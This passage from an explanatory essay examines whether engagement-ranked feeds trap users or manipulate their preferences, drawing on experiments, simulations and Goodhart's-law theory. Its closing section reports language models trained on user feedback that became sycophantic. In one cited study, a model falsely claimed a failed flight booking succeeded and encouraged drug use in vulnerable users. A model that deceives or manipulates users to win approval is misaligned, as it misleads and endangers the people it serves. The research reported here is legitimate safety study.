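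People with perfect self-control can still use an app and wish they didn't. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which American college students put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram, with real money at stake. According to an early brief on the paper, users wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if others in their network stayed. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

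These answers are consistent, although they look contradictory. If a world in which nobody in the student's network uses TikTok is worth $0 to her, then using it along with everyone else is worth −$28, because she would pay $28 to get to the world without it. Being the only person without TikTok is worth $59 less than that, or −$87, because she would need $59 to leave alone.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
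|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except her | −$87 | −$57 |

A student who fears missing out is right to stay on the platform as long as her friends do, and she would make the same choice after careful thought. More willpower would only move her to the bottom row, so her problem is a collective trap rather than weakness of will. Someone who scrolls past her bedtime can solve the problem by locking her phone, but the student needs other people to leave with her.

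The trap also differs from the polluted lake in the fourth section, where every fish farmer had a reason to turn off his filter. A student who returned to Instagram after all her friends had left would find much less there, so an agreement to leave might hold. TikTok could be harder to stay away from, because most of what people watch there comes from strangers.

Estimates of the share of users who are worse off because a platform exists have changed slightly. The early brief put it at 64% for TikTok and 48% for Instagram, while *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, an article on the 2024 version of the research, gives 60% and 46%. Students may not be typical users, since their social lives depend heavily on people of the same age in the same place. Some may also have offered money to rid the campus of TikTok because they thought it was bad for other people, even if it didn't make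 them worse off themselves.

### What people would lose

The same experiments contain some of the best evidence in the platforms' favour. A student who wants $59 to give up TikTok gets something from using it when her friends do too. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment thought their phones made their lives better, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

Overuse also harms people less than the lost hours suggest. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They put the yearly benefit to American users of a single large platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. Both can be true because the extra minutes are usually the least valuable ones. Someone who meant to watch for 80 minutes and watched for two hours has wasted some time but may still have enjoyed most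 of the evening.

Benefits on this scale are still consistent with the collective trap. Economists often estimate such benefits by asking how much people would need to be paid to quit alone, the method behind the students' $59 figure. Part of that sum compensates them for being left out, so a platform that makes non-users miserable will score well on this measure.

People who stop using social media feel only slightly better on average, which suggests that it doesn't make most people seriously unhappy. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a later experiment, giving up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks raised it by about 0.05 SD. Paying people to use their phones less also produced a gain of 0.09 SD,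 mainly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

A gain of 0.09 SD is still worth having, since it is roughly 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. These experiments may also understate what people would gain by leaving together. Each participant left the app while her friends were still using it (the bottom row of the table above), so any improvement in her mood came despite what she missed.

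### How much is due to ranking?

On average, people rate posts from an engagement feed almost the same as posts from a chronological one. The gap is noticeable but still modest for political posts, and on X it is larger for Democrats. How much the gap matters to a user depends on how much politics they see. About 32% of the posts that participants viewed in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment were about politics or social issues, but the experiment excluded people whose feeds contained very little of either. On Facebook, politics and news make up only a small proportion of what people see, according to *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, which reports another of the 2020 election experiments.

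The gap in time is much larger, at nearly a third of all use on average and far more for the worst-affected eighth of users. Ranking probably accounts for a minority of it. In Facebook's 2018 test, a partly chronological feed cut use by only 3%. Even if people would have regretted all of that time, it is about a tenth of the 31% that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems. This comparison is very rough because the two experiments involved different people and apps, time on Facebook was still falling when its test ended, and short-video feeds may depend on ranking far more than feeds of friends' posts do.

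A chronological feed is also part of a product designed to hold attention. The product can send notifications, scroll endlessly and be within reach all day. The collective trap doesn't require a clever algorithm either, because a student without Instagram would miss her friends' plans even if the app showed posts in chronological order. Ranking may help to set the trap by attracting enough people to make leaving difficult, but the students put a price on the whole platform rather than on ranking alone.

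These comparisons are also weak evidence of how good a feed could be, because chronological order is in some respects a poor baseline. A better experiment, which platforms already have the software to run, would give people different rankings, offer everyone the same time limits and measure which group locked itself out more.

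## Do recommender systems change people to make them more predictable?

The comparisons in the previous section took people's wishes as given and asked how well a feed matched them. Stuart Russell argues that a feed also changes those wishes. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that the way for an algorithm to get more clicks is to alter users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". His argument has four steps:

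1. The algorithm's objective is to maximise clicks.
2. What the algorithm shows people can change what they want.
3. Predictable people click more, because the algorithm can more reliably find something they will click on. People with extreme political views tend to be predictable.
4. The algorithm therefore learns to make people more predictable, just as it would learn any other way of getting clicks.

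Russell thinks this has already happened, and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

The first step is too simple, since no large platform ranks by clicks alone, but the argument applies equally to other kinds of engagement. The second step requires people's tastes to change, not just their knowledge. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will click on more of its videos, but she may always have liked that sort of thing.

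The third step is not obvious, because predictability helps a feed only if the person consistently chooses what suits her. A person who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable. In a standard model of choice, the probability that a person picks an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how consistent she is. Given a choice between an item worth 1 to her and an item worth 0, she picks the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 98% of the time if β is 4. A feed that knows her tastes would therefore gain by raising her β.

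The fourth step is the most demanding. To learn that changing people increases clicks, an algorithm has to connect a post it showed today with clicks that come much later. Changing what people want is hard, so any gain may be too small to detect among the other reasons people click. Showing people what they already like is also a much easier way to get clicks. One can consistently believe that a sufficiently capable system would manipulate its users' preferences and doubt that today's feeds do.

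### From posts to opinions to clicks

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to check whether a system has an incentive to influence a particular variable, such as a user's opinions. The method uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its objective. This is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the system's decision, through the variable, to the objective.

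Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on:

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The recommender may therefore do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional people's clicks are easier to predict. It can't do better by changing the opinions a user held before seeing the posts, because the posts can't affect those. Side effects such as lost sleep don't help it either, unless they affect her clicks.

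The formal definition uses a thought experiment to isolate the effect of a user's opinions. Suppose the recommender's best policy is to show her cookery posts, and she clicks on 10% of them. Now imagine that she sees the same cookery posts but has the opinions that political posts would have given her. If her click rate would differ at all, her opinions affect the objective and the recommender has an incentive to control them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't compare the strength of incentives, so they don't answer the objection that the gain may be too small to learn from.

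One proposal is to remove the recommender's incentive to change users by changing its objective. A separate model learns the user's original preferences, and the recommender is rewarded for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks she makes. Changing her opinions then doesn't increase the reward, but finding posts she would like still does. The predictions must describe the user as she was at the start. One way to do this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if people saw it on its own.

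Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later found that the redesign may not work as intended. Engineers usually train such models on records of past clicks from people whose opinions were changing as they used the service. Suppose that people in those records who saw one conspiracy video became more likely to click on the next. The model might then predict many clicks for a series of conspiracy videos, even for someone with no initial interest in them. The recommender would choose the series, but it would have chosen something else if people reacted to such videos differently. This would meet the adaptation test from the third section, so the recommender would be influencing that person in a goal-directed way, even though it gets no reward for their real clicks.

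The original diagram is the same however the engineers obtained the model, so it can't show whether the redesign is safe. Kenton and colleagues' own diagrams can show this because they also include how each part of the system would respond if another part worked differently.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) raises a more practical problem. People's interests also change on their own, so the company would have to keep updating the model and distinguish those changes from the ones the recommender caused.

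### Why planning ahead matters

Training a ranking model only to predict the next click does little to reward changing users. Even if showing a user an unwelcome post would make her easier to please next week, her failure to click on it counts against showing it today, and next week's clicks don't count.

Reinforcement learning can take later clicks into account. It usually gives them less weight the further away they are, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

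Total = clicks now + γ × clicks at the next step + γ² × clicks at the step after that + …

Suppose an unwelcome post loses 0.2 clicks now but adds 0.05 at each of the next ten steps. If γ is 0.9, the later clicks are worth 0.29 in total, so the post is worth showing. If γ is 0.5, they are worth 0.05, and if γ is 0, they are worth nothing, so in both cases the post is not worth showing.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) write that recommenders have traditionally optimised for short-term engagement, but that there is a growing trend towards optimising for long-term engagement, citing work at YouTube and Meta. Facebook, for instance, has experimented with using reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Whether that system had any incentive to change users' preferences depends on what it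 could observe about the users.

Short-sighted training is also a less reliable safeguard than it seems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that the way a system learns can keep it from finding an incentive that exists. The paper uses a small game to test what would reveal such an incentive. At each step, a program either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends partly on what it did at the previous step.

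| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a whole point at the next step. A program that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore always defect, even though it would earn more over time by always cooperating. Cooperating represents manipulating users, because it gives up some reward now to make later rewards easier to get.

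Ordinary short-sighted programs nearly always defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The individual programs were as short-sighted as before, but large populations often learned to cooperate, because programs that happened to cooperate got higher rewards and the outer loop copied them. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any outer loop, even though the researchers had set it to value only immediate rewards (a discount factor of zero).

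A platform's live tests resemble this outer loop. Its ranking model may optimise only for the next click, but the company keeps the versions that do best over days or weeks. If one version happens to change people's tastes in a profitable way, it may win the test without anyone knowing why. But a company compares far fewer versions than population-based training does, and does so far less often, so its tests are a much weaker way of finding such effects.

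### What happened to simulated users

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news service. Its users belong to different types, each with its own interests and level of loyalty to the service. The system predicts what kind of article a user will click on and puts one at the top. The researchers assume that users become more interested in the topics they see at the top, and return more often if the articles suit them.

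In 20 runs, adding the outer loop made the predictions more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The effect appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps almost all the remaining users were usually of one type. A service can therefore end up with predictable users without changing anyone's interests, if the unpredictable ones leave.

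Kasirzadeh and Evans designed their simulation so that a recommender could gain by polarising people. The recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on one from either of the other sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance. This effect greatly simplifies a finding from research on real social media users.

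A Q-learning recommender learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying the user's views, and the second quarter showing mainly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them. By the second half the user was more firmly left-wing, and the recommender showed mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist, for whom it doesn't work, but did use it on partisans with views that had not appeared in training.

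Such a sacrifice could gain more clicks than it loses. Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones would reduce her clicks by about 2.4. If that raised her chance of clicking on left-wing articles to 75%, the remaining 22 articles would bring in 7.7 extra clicks.

Yet a crude alternative performed about as well as the recommender. It chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find the result more worrying for this reason, because training kept producing a manipulative policy when a safer one would have done nearly as well. But the alternative also polarised partisans by accident, because it showed them a few articles from the other side. Comparing the recommender with a policy that never polarised people would give a better estimate of how much it gained from doing so.

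Russell co-authored the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, which comes close to testing his argument directly. It represents each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all the users start near 130 degrees. They gradually adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. Their consistency, β, depends on their taste. It has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and another of 4 at 270 degrees, so some tastes make users much more predictable than others.

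The researchers trained a short-sighted recommender, one that maximised long-run engagement, and a long-run recommender with a penalty for changing people's tastes. They then scored the items that users chose against users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
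|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender achieved 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, and drove people's tastes towards a single part of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved people in the same direction but not as far. The penalty prevented most of the harm but reduced the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. The paper calls that reduction slight, though a company might consider it significant.

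Carroll and colleagues say that they chose conditions in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. A news item from CITRIS, a University of California research institute, overstated the result by reporting that the study had revealed certain recommender systems trying to manipulate people's preferences and moods. The study showed this only in simulated systems.

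Real people may also be harder to influence than simulated ones. *Human Compatible* describes how an algorithm can reshape users, but people sometimes notice how a feed is affecting them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to stop their opinions from drifting, whereas in earlier models recommendations influence everyone who receives them.

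### Drift without an incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a method intended to remove the incentive to change people. Its example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river. A robot using the paper's method scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short path.

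They applied the same idea to Krueger and colleagues' toy news service. When choosing which systems to copy, they scored each one as if its recommendations had not affected users' interests. Over 100 runs, this slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate system causes more change because it shows each user the same topics more often.

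In this simulation, people's interests change in a way that makes them easier to serve, even when the system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore call their method safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly resistant, since people hear arguments from many directions. But they also imagine a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise her. A short-sighted feed would show it to her simply because she would click on it.

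### What happens to real users

The bedtime campaign on a Chinese video platform, described in the fifth section, changed what a live recommender showed people afterwards. But Luo and colleagues think the recommender had detected tastes people already had. The platform's staff also planned the campaign, so the episode doesn't show an algorithm searching for ways to change people.

Critics have accused YouTube of leading viewers down a "rabbit hole" of increasingly extreme videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the audits that tested this claim. Ribeiro and colleagues traced nearly six million commenters across 349 channels and found that people who commented on the less extreme right-wing and "intellectual dark web" channels were more likely to comment on far-right ones later. But comments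 can't show whether YouTube's recommendations led people there or whether they would have gone anyway.

Other researchers used automated accounts. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 of them and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. In another audit, videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave automated accounts the viewing histories of real people, and found that recommendations soon stopped reflecting an extremist history once an account switched to moderate videos. Since an automated account has no opinions to change, these audits can't measure how YouTube's recommendations affect people.

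Liu and colleagues studied the effect on people by building a site that looked like YouTube and used recommendations they had collected from it. In three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the four were evenly split. A fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

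The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. This is good evidence against the idea that half an hour of one-sided recommendations radicalises the average viewer, especially since the slant was stronger than YouTube's own at the time. As the researchers acknowledge, it is much weaker evidence about years of viewing or about a small group of vulnerable people. It also doesn't refute Russell's argument, which requires a change in what people will click on, because a viewer could develop a taste for angry videos about gun control without changing her views on it.

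The clearest evidence that a real feed changes opinions comes from a 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one ended up with views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those of people who stayed on the chronological feed. For instance, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Switching had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

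People who made the opposite switch did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had not switched. They would still see those accounts' posts if they returned to the chronological feed. Another possible explanation is that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed were easier to influence. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality.

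This may also explain why giving Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 election didn't change their political attitudes. They had already used the algorithmic feeds and still followed the same accounts, so switching the algorithm off may have come too late. Leaving a platform altogether is a bigger change, and Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

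Milli and colleagues point out that the Facebook and Instagram study also couldn't detect effects that ranking has by changing what people post, as when political parties became more negative after Facebook changed its formula. In their own study, readers felt better about their political side and worse about the other after tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after chronological tweets. But they measured these feelings immediately after each tweet, so it is unclear whether the feelings lasted.

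### Does the change serve the objective?

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, a recommender is exploiting its influence over people if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Researchers can simulate that world and retrain the system in it, but they can't create it with real users.

The X experiment falls well short of this test. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the experiment doesn't show that people used X more because their opinions had changed. More engaging posts could have increased use while their political slant separately changed opinions. The results also fit Russell's account poorly. If the algorithm had been making people predictable by pushing them to extremes, we would expect Democrats to have become more left-wing, but their views hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues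 note that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. That would be a different explanation from one based on what the algorithm learned.

The change in whom people follow is more likely than the change in their opinions to have served the system's objective. X's 2026 formula scores posts higher if they are likely to lead someone to follow an account. If the 2023 system worked similarly, getting people to follow new accounts directly served its objective, and the change in their opinions could have been a by-product.

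Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of a real feed, one trained only to predict the next click and the other trained on long-run engagement. If the long-run version was manipulating people, it would sometimes show them posts they were unlikely to click on, and their tastes would then shift so that they clicked more later. Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that the system was only showing people unfamiliar posts to find out what they like. This exploration should stop once the system has learned a user's tastes, whereas the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation began manipulating users at about that point.

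A company could look for warning signs before launching a new recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change their tastes. The model's scores were sometimes very inaccurate, but it still correctly rated the recommender with the penalty above the one without it. This would be harder with real people, because nobody can observe their tastes directly to check the predictions. The company could at least check whether the model correctly predicted users' next clicks.

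## Is this the same failure as a misspecified objective in machine learning?

Russell's click-maximising feed is an example of a wider problem in AI, in which a machine successfully pursues an objective that isn't quite right. Researchers call an objective misspecified if it omits or distorts something that its designer or the people it affects care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to score highly by going round in circles and hitting targets, so it never finished the race.

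### Goodhart's law

Economists noticed the general problem first. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and feeds provide examples of each.

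The regressional variant comes from ordinary error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, some of the videos with the longest viewing times will be ones that people left running while they talked to someone else. An engineer can allow for this error by discounting high scores but can't eliminate it.

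In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds for ordinary values no longer holds for extreme ones. Someone who watches for twenty minutes has probably enjoyed herself more than someone who leaves after two, but this is little evidence that someone who watches for six hours has enjoyed herself even more.

The causal variant occurs when a company raises the measure without improving what it stood for. If people with longer sessions return sooner only because they have more free time, lengthening sessions would not bring anyone back sooner.

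The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. According to a possibly untrue story, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A creator who ends every video with a provocative question because comments improve the video's ranking is doing much the same thing.

### When does a bad proxy do harm?

A proxy can be poor without making anyone worse off. Suppose the engagement a post receives, E, is the sum of two parts. V is the post's value to the user on reflection, and T is temptation, meaning everything else about the post that holds her attention:

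E = V + T

Suppose also that V and T vary from post to post and are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and any relationship between them is a straight line. If a feed selects posts with one more unit of engagement, their expected value changes by:

[Var(V) + Cov(V,T)] ÷ [Var(V) + Var(T) + 2 × Cov(V,T)]

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is negative if tempting posts tend to be less valuable. The denominator is the variance of E, which is always positive, so selecting for engagement lowers expected value only if Cov(V,T) is below −Var(V). The covariance can be that negative only if temptation varies more than value does, so it isn't enough for tempting posts to be somewhat worse than others.

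*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same slope for very strong selection. It assumes that the goal varies more than the error in the proxy, which rules out the harmful case.

The table shows what happens if value has a standard deviation of 1 and temptation has a standard deviation of 2. The average post has a value of 0. If a feed could rank 500 posts directly by value, the top post would have a value of about 3.04.

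| Correlation between value and temptation | Change in value per extra unit of engagement | Expected value of the most engaging of 500 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.29 | 2.30 |
| 0 | +0.20 | 1.36 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.08 | −0.38 |
| −0.9 | −0.57 | −2.05 |

If value and temptation are independent, ranking by engagement achieves less than half of what is possible but is still much better than choosing at random. If their correlation is −0.6, it is slightly worse than random.

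The correlation may differ between kinds of post. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly above a chronological one overall, but rated its political tweets lower. We would expect this if the correlation were strongly negative for politics and weaker elsewhere, although Twitter's formula did not rank by engagement alone.

The calculation depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. But if a few posts are enormously tempting, they will take the top places almost regardless of their value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the danger depends on how often the gap between the proxy and the goal is extremely large. They call Goodhart's law weak if pushing the proxy too far is merely useless, and strong if it is harmful.

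Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. Stronger selection then drives the expected value of the goal towards its minimum. In one version, once the score needed for selection is high enough, each doubling of it cuts that expected value to about a quarter of what it was. Facebook's scores do seem to have extreme values, since a few posts scored as high as a billion. But this doesn't show whether value or temptation produced those scores, because a post can also be extremely popular for good reasons.

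### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more pessimistic result about objectives that omit something. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine changes the world to score higher on that objective until no further improvement is possible.

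If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the process would not have settled.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's overall loss can be arbitrarily large. Pushing the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable, for instance because each attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall low enough for the damage to outweigh the gains.

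Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The user's attention and the space on the screen are limited, which they represent by requiring the squares of the four attributes to add up to no more than 100. Suppose the designer can measure only the first two, and that no attribute can fall below zero. With starting values chosen for illustration, the system might develop like this:

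| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system measures | Everything the designer values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system makes things better by the designer's own standards. A company that checked its results partway would have good reason to continue, and its measure would keep rising to the end.

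A day's 24 hours are also a shared resource. A user who spends an hour on an app can't spend it asleep or with friends, so an objective that counts only time on the app favours taking time from everything else. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people would do nothing but scroll, but Meta's milestone for Instagram in 2026 was 46 minutes a day. In the model, the machine controls every attribute, whereas a feed can only influence its users, who can put the phone down.

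Time also fits the second theorem less well than the first. Hours of sleep can't fall below zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an unlimited loss, although getting no sleep would still do serious harm. Some improvements need no extra time. If a feed replaces a false story with an accurate one of the same length, the user is better informed without spending longer reading.

The paper considers two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing the omitted attributes, which protects them without anyone having to measure how much they matter. The cap on children's daily use in Meta's settlement works a little like this, by protecting the rest of the day. The other is to update the objective regularly so that it includes whatever the person currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the machine makes small changes and doesn't waste resources. YouTube's moves from clicks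 to viewing time and then to predicted ratings look similar, but users don't update YouTube's objective, and the guarantee applies to the person who does.

### Whose aim does the objective miss?

The boat-racing program failed by its builders' standards, since OpenAI wanted it to finish the race. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". The misleading thumbnails that spread when YouTube ranked videos by clicks fit this definition, because YouTube didn't want them.

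Now suppose that a company wants revenue and ranks posts by expected viewing time. Viewing and revenue both rise, while many users lose sleep and regret it. The objective captures the company's aim well, so it is misspecified only relative to what users want.

A system can be aligned with its operator but misaligned with its user, without deceiving anyone or developing a goal of its own. If a company uses it to raise retention, for example, it can learn which features of the service make people leave and remove those features.

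One reply is that alignment only means getting a machine to pursue its operator's target reliably, so this feed is perfectly aligned and the complaint is about the company. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a broader definition, by which a system is misaligned if its objective differs from the welfare of the "relevant humans", including the designer, the user and anyone else affected. But they also describe AI design as ultimately cooperative, with the designer setting a goal that the machine in principle shares. That description fits a company and its ranking model much better than it fits a company and its users.

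Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main proposal is to treat a misspecified objective as an incomplete contract. Someone who agrees to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has not said what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Contracts have such gaps because people can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and courts can't check whether some terms were kept. Objectives for machines have gaps for similar reasons. Law and custom fill many of the gaps in contracts between people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to be able to draw on law and custom too.

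The comparison also applies to the agreement between a user and a platform. No term covers what the app should do if the user meant to stop at eleven, and it would be hard to prove afterwards that she regretted staying. Some gaps may also be deliberate. Economists have found that one party may not mention a missing term if doing so would reveal information that makes the contract worth less to that party. A company whose research showed that people regretted using a feature would have such a reason to stay silent. The Los Angeles jury's finding of negligence filled a gap roughly as courts do in contract disputes.

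The three diagnoses call for different remedies.

| Diagnosis | How to recognise it | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | The company would change the objective for its own purposes if it understood the results | Extra notifications that reduced Facebook use over a year | Better measures and longer tests |
| Conflict of interest | The company understands the results and still gains from the objective | A feed that profitably keeps people up later than they want | Laws, liability or a different source of revenue |
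| Incomplete contract | Nobody has settled what the service owes the user in this situation | A user who meant to stop at eleven | Default terms set by law or custom, or limits that she sets herself |

A ranking formula may serve the company's goal badly while that goal also conflicts with what users want. Better measurement could then make things worse for users, because the company would pursue its goal more effectively.

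Economic theory gives some reason to hope that the conflict is small, because in an ideal competitive market, voluntary trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as a form of alignment. But it requires, among other things, a market for every effect that people have on each other, and the students who would pay to have everyone leave TikTok had no such market.

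### Language models trained to please

Language models are a useful comparison because companies train them partly on people's reactions. In a common method, a second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that this second model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could produce causal Goodhart. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the scoring model may start to favour length, and the language model will then write longer answers that are no better. The researchers thought that the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately.

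In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

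The few users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

This resembles the Instagram launches that passed their own tests but together did damage. It is also closer to the boat race than to a conflict of interest, because the update missed OpenAI's own aim. The company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and it acted quickly once it noticed the problem.

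Experiments with simulated users suggest that more serious failures are possible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. When a tool for booking flights failed, the model learned to say that it had made the booking, or to question whether the user should travel. In the role of a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would reward this behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with the rest. These users may have been easier to recognise than real ones, because the researchers included hints in their backgrounds that they were gullible or dependent.

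In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied competition for an audience. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. Another model played 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the two writing models on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, on the audience's stated reasons.

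The table gives results for that version. Each row describes a single trained model, whereas the abstract combines some gains and harms from different models or training methods. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat its original version 55% of the time.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
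| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
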